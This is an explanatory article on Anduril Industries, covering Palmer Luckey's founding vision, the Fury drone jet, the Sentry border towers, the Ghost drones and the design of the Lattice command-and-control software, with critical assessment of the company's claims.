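# Palmer Luckey's founding vision for Anduril and the Lattice AI platform

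## Why did Palmer Luckey start a defense company, and why put software first?

Anduril Industries is an American company that makes military drones, surveillance towers, missiles and robot submarines. Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen founded it in April 2017. It is based in Costa Mesa, California, and has about 7,000 employees. Its products share one software platform, Lattice, which combines readings from several sensors, such as a radar and a camera, into one estimate of what an object is and where. This is called sensor fusion. Lattice is also a tool for command and control, the military's term for knowing where forces and threats are, deciding what to do and passing on the orders. It also gives machines some autonomy, the ability to carry out a task such as searching or tracking without a person steering each step.

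Schimpf runs the company as chief executive. Luckey, who became rich and famous through the Oculus virtual reality headset, is its public face, and the account of why Anduril exists comes mostly from him.

### From Oculus to Anduril

As a teenager, Luckey lied about his age to get a job at an Army-funded research center, where he worked on Bravemind, a program that used virtual reality to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress. He told the Hoover Institution (2026) that this job was where he first saw how badly the military buys technology. He then dropped out of college to build Oculus, which Facebook bought for $2 billion in 2014, when he was 21.

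Facebook and Luckey parted at the end of March 2017. Months earlier, the press had reported that he had given money to Nimble America, a pro-Trump group that campaigned against Hillary Clinton, and he confirmed donating $10,000. In June 2017, the New York Times' *Oculus Founder Works On A Virtual Border Wall* said he had left under pressure. Luckey says Facebook fired him for supporting Trump. Facebook denies it, and Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing in April 2018 that politics was not the reason.

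The idea of a defense company predated the quarrel. *Inside Palmer Luckey's Bid To Build A Border Wall* (Levy, 2018) traced it to June 2014, when Luckey met Stephens at a retreat in British Columbia hosted by Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm and an early investor in Oculus. Stephens had worked for an intelligence agency and then for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Founders Fund had hired him to find more companies like Palantir. He found none apart from Palantir and the rocket maker SpaceX, and later told The Generalist that "there was nothing to miss." Luckey had been reading about the troubled head-up display of the F-35 fighter, and thought methods from consumer electronics would improve it and cut its cost.

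Stephens and some of his Palantir colleagues had also been discussing a software start-up for the military, so the idea was never Luckey's alone. Three of the five founders came from Palantir. They knew how to build software for government agencies and sell it to them, which Luckey had never done. Schimpf had been Palantir's head of engineering. Stephens spent the winter of 2016–17 working on defense for Trump's transition team, which was useful because he would soon be selling to the Pentagon. Chen came from Oculus and had served in the National Guard.

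A week after Luckey left Facebook, the first four founders (Schimpf joined later) invited about half a dozen possible recruits to his house and showed them a pitch deck. In it, they promised that Anduril would be "the next great defense company." The product ideas, as Levy recounted them, included autonomous long-range bombers, swarms of attack drones and "perimeter security on a pole." Luckey also wanted to make a headset for soldiers, but his investors feared a grudge match with Facebook and talked him out of starting with it, according to *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back* (Mathews, 2024). The founders needed a quick sale, so they began with the perimeter security idea, which became a surveillance tower for the Mexican border.

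### The complaint about incentives

In NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), Luckey said he founded Anduril because the large established contractors, or primes, such as Lockheed Martin, RTX and Boeing, had neither the talent nor the incentive to invest in artificial intelligence and robotics. He said the companies that did have the talent, such as Google, Facebook and Apple, "were refusing to work with the U.S. national security community."

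The incentive half of Luckey's argument is about cost-plus contracts, which repay the maker's costs and add a fee. His example is a $6 million product that a clever engineer could make for $3 million. If the fee is 6%, a figure he also uses, the government pays $6.36 million for the original product, including $360,000 in profit for the maker. Cutting the cost to $3 million lowers the government's bill to $3.18 million, but it also halves the maker's profit to $180,000.

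The arithmetic is right, but the example simplifies how the contracts work. Federal rules forbid a fee set as a percentage of whatever the maker ends up spending. In the common form, the two sides fix the fee in dollars at the start, and a maker that then finds savings keeps the same fee. Other versions pay a bonus for coming in under the target cost. Many defense contracts are fixed-price, so the maker keeps what it saves, at least until the next negotiation. Luckey is still right that makers have a disincentive to cut costs, but it is slower and weaker than his example suggests. Negotiators consider the expected cost when they set the next fee, so a firm that makes its products cheaply shrinks its own future business.

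Stephens wrote in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022) that defense companies put 1 to 4% of revenue into their own research, compared with 10 to 20% at big technology companies, and that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts draw a single bidder. The research comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it leaves out the development work that the government pays prime contractors to do. The longer version of the essay, which Acquisition Talk excerpted in *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), traces the problem back to the planning and budgeting rules that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the early 1960s.

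P.W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, told NPR that it is a "mythology" to think innovation happens in one place, and that the primes are doing exciting work too. In Anduril's own market, for example, Northrop Grumman paid for its own entry in the Air Force's drone fighter competition, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). Northrop lost, but it did what Luckey says the incentives discourage.

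The charge that technology companies were refusing defense work fits 2018 better than the spring of 2017, when Anduril was founded. The best-known refusal came in April 2018, when more than 3,100 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI effort. Google was doing the work at the time and later decided not to renew the contract. Microsoft began developing combat goggles for the Army the same year. There was certainly reluctance in Silicon Valley, where many people thought defense work made you "an evil person," as Anduril investor Joe Lonsdale told Levy.

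In a June 2017 statement, reprinted in IBTimes UK's *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey working on defence startup*, Luckey complained that "the pace of innovation has been slowing for decades" despite record spending, and called for "a new kind of defense company." An outline of the incentive argument appeared by 2018, when Stephens told Levy that Anduril's plan to own its towers and lease them out gave the company a reason to keep development costs low. The attack on cost-plus contracts by name comes from a later talk, which Janes' *Anduril's Luckey seeks to break the Pentagon's cost-plus contracting model* covered. The grander account, in which Luckey saw a "national divorce" between Silicon Valley and the military and set out to mend it, comes from the 2026 interview. He may well have thought all of this in 2017, but he has also told an interviewer, Walker, in *Palmer Luckey*, that he is a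 "techno-partisan" with an agenda and no duty of neutrality, so it seems fair to give more weight to the early statements.

### Products first, and software under the products

Luckey calls Anduril a "defense product company." It decides what to build, pays for the development, and sells the finished product, whereas a contractor waits for the government to specify what it wants and then bills for the work. Anduril keeps the difference if it builds cheaply and takes the loss if nobody buys. Luckey accepts that this cannot work for everything. No company can build a $14 billion aircraft carrier on the chance that the Navy will want it, since there is no other customer.

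The preference for software goes back to Oculus. Older headsets used heavy, expensive optics to deliver an undistorted picture. Luckey told Walker that he instead designed a lens only for a wide view, low weight and low cost, which software could not provide. The cheap lens distorted the image badly, so software distorted it the opposite way beforehand, and the eye saw straight lines. Anduril applied the same trade to defense. Schimpf said in 2018 that a camera doesn't need to see as far if software can recognize what is in the picture, so a tower can do without the most expensive lenses and thermal sensors.

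Putting software first also makes business sense. A company can reuse much of its code for fusing sensor data or assigning tasks in its next product, so a small firm can afford to sell towers, aircraft and submarines at once. Software also changes faster than hardware. Stephens's essay recommends shipping a basic version early, watching where it fails and correcting it continuously, which is hard to do with physical parts such as a fighter jet's wing.

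Anduril put software first, but it also took hardware seriously from the start. Chris Brose, the chief strategy officer, said in Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies* that Anduril had been "both a software and a hardware company" since its first day. Some of its hardware came from companies it acquired. It bought the makers of its Altius drone in 2021 and of its Dive-LD submarine in 2022, and a rocket motor company in 2023.

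### Fury as a test

Luckey's favorite evidence for the model is Fury, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force designated the YFQ-44A. It is part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program to supply semi-autonomous jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In the Hoover interview, Luckey said that Anduril put $900 million of its own money into the aircraft and its factory, beat Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman, and went from contract to first flight in 556 days. He called this the fastest new fighter program ever, then conceded that one from the Korean War might have matched it.

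General Atomics, a nearer competitor, beat Anduril to first flight. The Air Force gave both companies contracts in April 2024. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A on August 27, 2025, and Anduril flew Fury 65 days later, on October 31, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. The Air Force had expected both aircraft to fly by the end of the summer, as The Aviationist's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Flies for the First Time* (2025) noted. Anduril attempted something harder, though. General Atomics began with an operator flying the aircraft from a ground station, while Fury flew its first mission semi-autonomously, with an operator monitoring it but not flying it by hand.

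The starting point of the 556 days is more of a problem. An Anduril executive described them as running from "clean-sheet design" to takeoff, and *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Begins Flight Testing for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a page by DFJ Growth, one of the company's investors, explains that the phrase means no existing airframe, product or codebase was reused. But Blue Force Technologies, a small firm in North Carolina, had been developing Fury since 2019, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Acquires UAS Developer Blue Force Technologies*, and Janes reported that the Air Force funded it as a practice opponent for fighter pilots. By the time Anduril bought the firm in September 2023, Fury had passed its critical design review, the point at which a design is detailed enough to build, and its propulsion system had been through wind-tunnel tests. Anduril then changed the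 design heavily for the competition, perhaps so much that its engineers think of the result as new. An outsider would more naturally say that Fury took about six years, with public money at the beginning and again from 2024, and Anduril's own capital in between, after the Air Force dropped the original program.

Carrying it through the gap was still valuable. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, four months ahead of schedule. The two companies are to deliver at least 150 by the end of the decade. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury from Anduril's new Ohio factory had left the line by the end of July. By September the Fury had flown alongside F-35s, though Newdick (2026) wrote in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that the company was still working toward a true demonstration of crewed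 and uncrewed jets operating as a team.

The terms of the order are a little awkward for a company that puts software first. The Air Force is buying the aircraft and the software that flies its missions separately, and Anduril has won the hardware contract but is still competing for the software one. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace as the three companies with funding to finish that software, and the service plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

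### Whose money, and whose savings?

Anduril's revenue was about $1 billion in 2024 and $2.2 billion in 2025, and Luckey's Hoover interviewer cited a projection of $4.3 billion for 2026. In May 2026 the company raised $5 billion from investors including Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of $61 billion, or about 14 times that projected revenue. Its first outside funding was a $17.5 million round in 2017 led by Founders Fund, where Stephens was and remained a partner.

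"Our own money" is therefore largely venture capital, and the latest round alone is bigger than a year's sales. This shifts risk away from taxpayers, because the investors lose money if a product fails. It also means nobody yet knows whether the model pays for itself. Luckey says Anduril could turn a profit at any moment but prefers to reinvest, and that he can continue doing so for at least another four or five years.

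He also says that Anduril's most mature products earn a margin of about 40% while selling for a tenth of the competition's price, and that Anduril makes more on them than its rivals make on theirs, in dollars as well as in percentage. The claim about dollars is doubtful for any single sale. A rival's $100 product with a 6% fee on cost earns about $5.70, while a $10 product with a 40% margin earns $4. Anduril earns more only if the rival's fee is below roughly 4%, or if the low price brings in many more orders.

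Luckey says the first page of Anduril's pitch deck said the company would save taxpayers "hundreds of billions of dollars a year" by making tens of billions. In his 2022 essay, Stephens mentions savings of only "billions," and credits them to the whole wave of new companies and methods. Anduril is currently too small to save hundreds of billions a year. Even if every dollar of the $4.3 billion replaced a purchase ten times as expensive, a very generous assumption, the saving would be about $39 billion a year, in a Pentagon budget of about $900 billion.

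Luckey calls the figure a goal and cites no audit for it. An audit would have to compare what the government pays for an Anduril product, including upkeep, with what it would have paid for the alternative. Nobody outside the government can do this for Fury, because its price is classified. The program's head, Col. Timothy Helfrich, said only that the two aircraft meet or beat the target of a third of the cost of an F-35, or under roughly $30 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

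## What did the first products, the Sentry tower and the Ghost drone, do?

Anduril's first two products monitored an area and reported what was in it. The Sentry tower began as a way to spot people crossing the US-Mexico border. Ghost, a drone built like a small helicopter, did similar work for soldiers.

### Why a tower?

*Inside Palmer Luckey's Bid To Build A Border Wall* explained that a surveillance tower suited a company that needed a quick sale, because the founders could build it from sensors and cameras already on the market. Stephens first imagined the tower guarding military outposts. Luckey suggested the border, where a tower would need similar components and the government might welcome something cheaper than Trump's wall. In June 2017, Anduril approached a California office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

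The department had already failed at this once with SBInet, a system of sensor towers meant to cover the border at an estimated cost of $7.6 billion. Boeing won the contract in September 2006. It promised cameras with a range of six miles, but they had trouble at half that distance. Deer, livestock and tumbleweeds set off the radar, and agents had to drive out to check the false alarms. The government canceled SBInet in January 2011. It had spent over $1 billion to cover 53 miles, about $19 million a mile, according to *'A $10-Million Scarecrow'* (Phippen, 2021), a history of these projects for Politico Magazine.

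Boeing's towers were 80 to 100 feet tall, while Anduril's first ones were 32 feet. Anduril's ran on solar panels, so they didn't need power lines or large generators in the desert. An unassembled tower fitted in a pickup truck, and a crew could put it up in an hour or two. Anduril also benefited from newer technology. Some sensors that cost a few dollars in 2018 had cost thousands a decade earlier, and software had become much better at recognizing images. Boeing could not have built the same tower in 2006, so the contrast is weaker evidence about the two companies' methods than it seems.

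### From the radar to the phone

A former head of engineering at Anduril recalled in Colossus that the first prototype was a telephone pole carrying a gaming PC in a weatherproof box and a motorized mount made for stage lights, with spikes to keep birds off the sensors.

In the 2018 version, a radar and a camera covered the land within about two miles. Software steered the camera, which took still pictures in quick succession. An image classifier then labeled whatever was moving as a person, a vehicle, an animal or a tumbleweed, with a confidence percentage. When it found a person, the system sent an alert to a phone, and the user could open the picture and follow a green box as it moved across the landscape. With the earlier SBInet system, agents had watched banks of screens around the clock.

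Anduril trained the classifier on publicly available data and tested it on a range in Apple Valley, California. In a certain light, it could mistake the rear end of a horse for a person. Later, towers at a spot popular with cyclists kept raising alerts, so Anduril's engineers spent a week retraining the software and then sent the towers an update. Matt Steckman, the company's chief revenue officer, told Phippen this story to show that the tower learns, though the tower did not retrain itself. Being able to update the software this way is still an advantage over SBInet, but it depends on Anduril continuing to pay engineers to do it.

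Seeing at night was harder because thermal cameras cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and worked poorly in wind and dirt. Luckey's solution was to fire a laser at the distant target in time with the camera's shutter, like a camera flash, so that a normal sensor could take the picture. Anduril found a cheap laser it could buy in bulk, made for a 600-watt cosmetic hair-removal device. Heat sensing returned later, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, describes the current autonomous towers as combining radar, thermal infrared and optical systems.

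### The two trials of 2018

Anduril ran an informal trial in Texas and an official one near San Diego. In Texas, it put three towers on a private ranch whose owner it had met through Will Hurd, a Republican congressman. Over 10 weeks, the towers helped agents catch 55 people and seize 982 pounds of marijuana. The San Diego trial, which the government paid for, led to 10 interceptions in its first 12 days.

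Quartz kept the CBP pilot program separate from the 55 people, but some later accounts don't. 404 Media mentions one right after the other, as if they belonged together. The Colossus article credits the early tower with "dozens of drug trafficking arrests," but 39 of the 55 people had no connection with drugs, which leaves 16.

At 7:41 on the morning of March 5, the system in Texas alerted Matt Grimm, one of the founders, at home in California. He saw a dozen people on his screen and told the rancher, who called the nearest patrol station. Agents caught 12 people later that morning, after the group had walked out of the towers' range. That group probably makes up more than a fifth of the Texas total.

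The trials showed that the towers could find people and that agents could act on the alerts. They didn't show how many of the 55 people the agents would have caught anyway, because there was no comparison with similar land without towers. It may be very few, since the rancher said his land had gone unpatrolled for decades. Nobody counted the people the towers missed, so the 55 could be nearly everyone who crossed or a small fraction. The published results also leave out the number of false alarms, although false alarms had contributed to SBInet's failure.

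### From 60 towers to more than 350

In July 2020, CBP made the towers a program of record, which gave them their own line in the budget. CBP had 60 towers at the time, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Makes Autonomous Surveillance Tower System A Program Of Record*. Anduril announced the 300th in a September 2024 release, *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST), Advancing Capability for Border Security* (ASDNews, 2024). By 2026, more than 350 of the standard towers were operating.

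In December 2025, CBP awarded Anduril a $363 million contract for over 200 of a larger tower model, which is 80 feet tall and has a range of more than five miles. Anduril had delivered more than 40 of them when it announced the deal in 2026, and was building over 15 a month, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*.

Larger totals in the press include other companies' towers. The *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives both 803 and 830 as the number of border towers in the field. These include fixed towers by the Israeli firm Elbit Systems and older remote cameras, so Anduril's share is a little over two-fifths. DHS plans to have about 2,300 towers by 2034, but Anduril may not build all the new ones because three vendors will compete for future orders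 of autonomous systems.

The system's price has stayed close to an early estimate. Hurd said in 2018 that a system like Anduril's would cost about half a million dollars a mile, compared with $24.5 million for a concrete wall. In 2024, DHS approved $34 million for up to 42 more of Anduril's towers, or about $800,000 each. At the two-mile spacing Quartz reported, that would be about $400,000 a mile, not counting upkeep or the agents who answer the alerts.

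### Do the towers work?

It is much harder to say whether fewer people cross undetected. When Phippen asked CBP in 2021 how it judged the towers, the agency listed measures such as availability, reliability and cyber resilience, which mostly describe whether the equipment is in working order. Steckman said the effect on migration was "a CBP question." CBP also argued that crediting towers, walls or agents alone with a fall in crossings would be too simple, because it uses them together.

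In 2017, GAO repeated a request for an analysis of how much surveillance technology contributes to arrests and seizures. Mark Borkowski, then a senior CBP official, had raised a good objection to such counts in 2013. If a tower deters people, there is nobody to arrest, so a fall in arrests doesn't show whether the tower works. CBP could still compare similar stretches of border with and without towers.

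Not much has changed since. GAO found that the existing towers meet the program's three key performance requirements, for detection, availability and data transmission, but none of those requirements covers arrests or missed crossings. The program has also run since 2022 without an approved baseline for its cost, schedule and performance, which CBP officials blamed on fluctuating funds and directed purchases of autonomous towers. Anduril says that its towers have identified hundreds of thousands of crossings, and HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry* repeats the figure, but it has the same gap as the 2018 counts.

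There is some evidence that people walk around the towers. Steckman told a Texas newspaper that detections rise for a few weeks after an installation and then fall, as traffic moves "to the east and west of the systems." A Border Patrol agent told Phippen that smugglers had begun shining laser pens at the camera to blind it.

Critics say that these detours kill people. Geoff Boyce and Sam Chambers mapped migrant deaths in southern Arizona for the three years before and the three years after SBInet's towers went up. The deaths increased and became concentrated on rocky slopes and in canyons, where walking is harder. The study concerns Boeing's towers, not Anduril's, and Border Patrol was also expanding in those years, so it can't isolate the towers' effect. Still, Steckman's description of traffic moving sideways suggests that Sentry could have a similar effect. In Fortune (2026), the Southern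 Border Communities Coalition said the same of border surveillance in general.

Anduril says its towers have led to "humanitarian" as well as law enforcement outcomes, according to Shephard Media's *New Anduril extended range sensor deployed at US–Mexican border*. Both sides could be right, since a tower may help agents find a lost person within its range while pushing someone else onto a more dangerous route outside it.

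The privacy complaint is easier to assess, because CBP has refused a specific limit on surveillance. In April 2026, it asked the city of San Clemente, California, for permission to put an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland that overlooks most of the city. CBP said the tower would be used to watch activity offshore. City officials proposed an agreement that would forbid surveillance of neighborhoods, and CBP rejected it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

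### Ghost

Luckey announced Ghost 4 in September 2020 in *China made the best drones. Now Anduril does*, and said soldiers had been using earlier versions for some time. He complained that American military units had been buying Chinese consumer drones for a few hundred dollars because they were better than American ones that cost hundreds of thousands. Congress had recently banned most of these purchases, which left a gap in the market.

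Ghost has one large main rotor, while most small drones have four or more rotors. The large rotor can hold up the same weight while pushing the air down more slowly, which takes less power and makes less noise, but it is harder to build and its flight software is harder to write. Luckey said Ghost 4 could fly for over 100 minutes with a useful load, compared with 24 to 27 minutes for the DJI Inspire 2, a $3,000 Chinese drone. He didn't give Ghost's price.

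The drone's computer could perform 32 trillion operations per second and analyzed the camera's images on board instead of in a distant data center, an approach called edge processing. A drone that needs a computer on the ground to interpret its video becomes much less useful when an enemy jams the link, and its transmissions can give away its position. Ghost could keep searching with its radio off. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Luckey wrote on Twitter that a drone "can't rely on fat data pipes in contested environments!" The same article remarked dryly that every drone maker now claimed autonomy.

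Rails above and below Ghost's body supplied power and data to swappable payloads, such as jammers, loudspeakers or a laser for guiding other weapons to a target. Luckey said it would be possible to arm Ghost itself, but that nobody had done so yet.

One operator could direct a group of Ghosts. A drone that was low on battery could call another to take over its task, according to Airforce Technology. A WIRED article reprinted by UAS Vision explained that Ghost used machine learning to find targets in images, but more conventional, rule-based software for critical decisions among the drones in a group. This division seems sensible, since it is hard to write rules for what a tank looks like but fairly easy to write one for when a drone should return to base.

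In September 2024, the U.S. Army chose two small drones for its companies, units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. They were Ghost X, an improved version of the Ghost, and the C100 from Performance Drone Works. Two months later, the Pentagon added both to Replicator, its effort to field cheap autonomous systems quickly, as Defense One's *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine* (2024) reported.

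### Ghost in Ukraine

Ghost's full record is worse than the Defense One headline suggests. Luckey told Michigan Public (2024) that Anduril had hardware in Ukraine from the second week of the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported in November 2025 that the company had sent about 40 Ghosts early in the conflict. Four people familiar with the matter said the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One with direct knowledge said Anduril had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a drone off its planned route.

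Ghost 4's main selling point was that it could analyze its own images, so it could do without a radio link, but it still needed to know where it was. Ghost X can navigate using its camera when satellite signals fail, according to Parsch's *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* (2024).

Anduril doesn't dispute that the early Ghosts had trouble. Its spokesperson told Reuters that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, proved the company had fixed them. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarizes a published reply in which Anduril added that Ghost X also met the standard in U.S. government electronic warfare tests. Anduril's account is plausible, but it is the company's own, and the Ukrainian military declined to comment, citing secrecy laws. Forty drones could not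 have mattered much in a war where Ukraine sent a million to the front in 2024 alone, 96% of them made in Ukraine.

The U.S. Army's experience is better documented and mostly good, though a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in cold, high-altitude and hot conditions, but said it needed better power management in extreme cold. Anduril says 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in exercises than units without it. The 300 percent figure means little unless we know what the company measured.

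### What the two had in common

Both products relied on ordinary parts. The tower used a hair-removal laser, and Ghost 4 used the same type of battery cell as Tesla's cars. In both, software picked out people or vehicles in images, so one person could watch a large area. Neither carried a weapon. People tried to defeat both, with laser pens on the border and jammers in Ukraine, so Anduril had to keep changing them after delivery. According to Scott in *UK Strategic Command explores AI-based force protection under Project TALOS*, the British military hired Anduril to demonstrate the two together in Project TALOS, a £3.8 million effort to protect bases, in which Sentry towers, ground sensors and Ghost 4 drones fed data into a single picture through Lattice.

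## How does Lattice work?

Lattice keeps a shared list of what is where, and sends jobs to the machines and people that can do them. Sensors add to the list, and operators see it as a map. Anduril does not publish its algorithms, but it does publish detailed documentation of the list and the jobs for outside programmers who want to connect a radar, a robot or an app.

### Entities, assets and tracks

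The basic record in Lattice is the entity, which represents anything that matters to an operator, such as a drone, a ship, a person or a keep-out zone on the map. Anduril's *Entities overview* describes it as "a bag of components." One component holds the entity's location, another marks it as friend or foe, and others list its sensors or battery state. A radar can locate an object long before anyone knows what it is, so Lattice accepts incomplete records.

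Every entity needs a unique ID, a marker for whether it is live, and the name of its source. It also needs an expiry time less than 30 days away, unless it is lasting, such as an airfield. The expiry time removes objects that have left. In an example in Anduril's *Publish entities*, an airplane disappears from the map after a minute unless its source sends a new reading.

Assets are entities, such as drones and towers, that friendly forces control and that can accept tasks. Tracks are entities that sensors are following but friendly forces don't control. A track isn't necessarily an enemy, and Anduril's sample tracks include a friendly airplane and a neutral bird.

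Each update carries a source time. Lattice accepts the update only if that time is newer than the one already on the record, according to Anduril's *Publish entity*. Suppose a camera reports a truck's position at 12:00:05, and its report from 12:00:02 then arrives late over a slow radio link. Lattice ignores the late report, so the truck doesn't jump backward on the map. The rule depends on accurate clocks. If a camera's clock ran a minute fast and a technician corrected it, Lattice would reject the camera's good reports for the next minute.

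### The mesh

The first Sentry towers and Ghost both relied on edge processing. Anduril's *Principles* tells outside programmers that they, too, should design for a network that may drop out at any time.

Each tower, vehicle or command post that runs Lattice is a node in a mesh, and passes entities and tasks to the others. A fuller version of Anduril's *Entities overview* explains that the nodes' pictures "eventually" become consistent. Two commanders can therefore see different maps for a while, especially if the link between them is down, so "a single picture" is a goal that Lattice doesn't always meet. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a network that still works after an enemy destroys the headquarters.

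Lattice sends photos and other files separately, as stored objects of up to about a gigabyte. According to Anduril's *Objects overview*, a node that lacks a file requests it from its neighbors and then tries the next layer of the network. A soldier's tablet can therefore show a track immediately and fetch the photo only if someone wants it.

### From detection to drone

Anduril documents the steps of a mission separately. Put together, they would go roughly like this for a person approaching a base:

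1. A Sentry tower detects a person and publishes a track with a location, the label "person," a source and an expiry time.
2. A camera on another tower sees the same person and publishes its own track. It can't edit the first one, because each entity belongs to the source that created it. Fusion software has to work out that the two tracks are one person and combine the positions.
3. An operator selects a drone on the map, chooses a task from the list of those it can do, sets the track as the objective and presses a button to execute it.
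4. The drone reports that it has received the task, acknowledges it, confirms that it will comply, and then reports that it is executing. If the task is beyond its capabilities, its software can reject it instead.
5. The drone flies over to look. It finishes by reporting success or failure, with an error message if something went wrong.

In Lattice, an agent is anything that accepts a task. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, it can be a machine, a group, a software service or a human, so the operator could have sent a patrol in the same way. The operator can also ask to cancel a task under way, but the agent's software may reject the request.

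Lattice doesn't wait for confirmation when it sends a task to a drone. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* warns that the drone may miss the task if the connection has silently dropped. To guard against this, Lattice can send a regular signal that shows the link is still working. One of the two connection methods sends this signal every 30 seconds by default, while the other sends it only if the programmer turns it on. If the drone missed a task, the task's status would stay at "sent," which would give an operator a clue that something was wrong.

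### Combining two sensors

Anduril doesn't publish its fusion method, so this illustration of how much the second sensor helps uses a textbook method called inverse-variance weighting. It weights each sensor's reading in proportion to one over its squared error.

Suppose the radar has a typical error of 30 meters and the camera 10 meters, and that the errors are independent. Each reading is weighted in proportion to the inverse of its squared error, 1/900 for the radar and 1/100 for the camera, which gives weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the radar puts the person 40 meters north of a gate and the camera puts them 20 meters north, the combined estimate is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 meters. Its typical error is 1/√(1/900 + 1/100), or about 9.5 meters.

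That is only half a meter better than the camera alone. In this case, the radar mainly helps by finding the person, because it can watch a wide area while the camera looks in one direction.

The assumption of independence is also strong. MathWorks' *Introduction to Track-To-Track Fusion*, a guide for engineers, points out that a maneuvering target can give all the sensors a common error. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the same weights would give a typical error of 10.8 meters, worse than the camera alone, but the software would still report 9.5. Good fusion software has to allow for this, and outsiders can't check how well Lattice does so.

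### Which parts are AI, and who decides?

Lattice divides work between machine learning and ordinary software much as Ghost does. Machine learning detects and classifies, while ordinary software with fixed rules handles the exchange of entities, the steps of a task and much of the coordination among drones. Programmers can add other AI. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* suggests translation and AI-generated summaries of tracks.

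A classifier in Lattice may mistake a horse for a person, while the platform's ordinary software fails because of a bad setting, a dropped link or a missing permission. The most serious public complaints concern the ordinary software.

A person usually assigns the task. A person can also change a track's label to hostile, following the unit's procedures. If two people change the same label at once, Lattice keeps the later change, according to the programming reference *lattice-sdk 0.1.2* on Docs.rs. In the customer's settings, administrators choose which entities go to which nodes, and operators can draw zones to confine a drone.

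However, Lattice's data format doesn't require a person to create a task or relabel a track, since software can do either. The customer must therefore insist on human approval, which matters much more when the task is to fire at something than when it is to look at it.

### More machines and more companies

In 2023 Anduril released Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which lets one operator direct many different uncrewed machines. ExecutiveBiz listed its functions as autonomous piloting, threat identification, coordinated maneuvers and management of the machines' communications and electronic signatures. The operator can give a group its mission and leave the flying to software, whereas in the drone example above the operator picked one drone for one job.

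In December 2024 Anduril opened its developer kit to other companies. A week earlier, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had given Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract to expand the mesh. Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* reported that Lattice could already translate data from more than a hundred types of sensor. The kit let sensor makers write their own translators without waiting for Anduril. The first 10 partners included Oracle, Textron and Saronic, a maker of uncrewed boats.

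The Pentagon office had hoped in early 2023 to find one system for everyone, but its experiments showed that headquarters staff need large amounts of data for plans that take hours or days, while frontline commanders need a little data immediately. The office found Lattice good at meeting the frontline need, though the office's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, said the mesh was "not the answer for everything."

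### How has it done in tests?

Lattice was part of a 2020 military exercise at White Sands, New Mexico, but most of the useful evidence is from 2025 and 2026.

Anduril says that in a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours and shot down four drones in four attempts (DefenseScoop, *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*, 2025). The Army then chose Lattice to direct its mobile defenses against small drones. The result is good, but the sample is small. A system that succeeded 80% of the time would still get a perfect score in about 41% of such trials.

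In May 2026 Anduril declared success in a larger exercise in Lithuania, which had more than 30 sensors and weapons on one Lattice network. *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, a Free Press article hostile to the company, noted that the Army hadn't publicly disputed this claim.

The biggest test has been Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's program to replace its separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one. Anduril's team won a $100 million prototype contract in July 2025, and the 4th Infantry Division tried the prototype in five exercises called Ivy Sting. By the fifth, the network had more than 65 nodes, according to Anduril. When the Army cut the satellite and commercial links and separated a unit from its headquarters, the unit could still share data locally and carry out an attack from start to finish. In another scenario, special operations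 troops found a target, Lattice suggested responses, a commander chose one, and a Marine rocket unit received the target without anyone retyping it. Anduril says this cut the process from hours to minutes.

The satellite test is the most impressive of these results, because the mesh's main purpose is to work without a distant server. However, Anduril gives no figures for errors or lost messages, and the improvement from "hours to minutes" is measured against soldiers copying data between old systems by hand. A rival's modern software might also have been faster than that.

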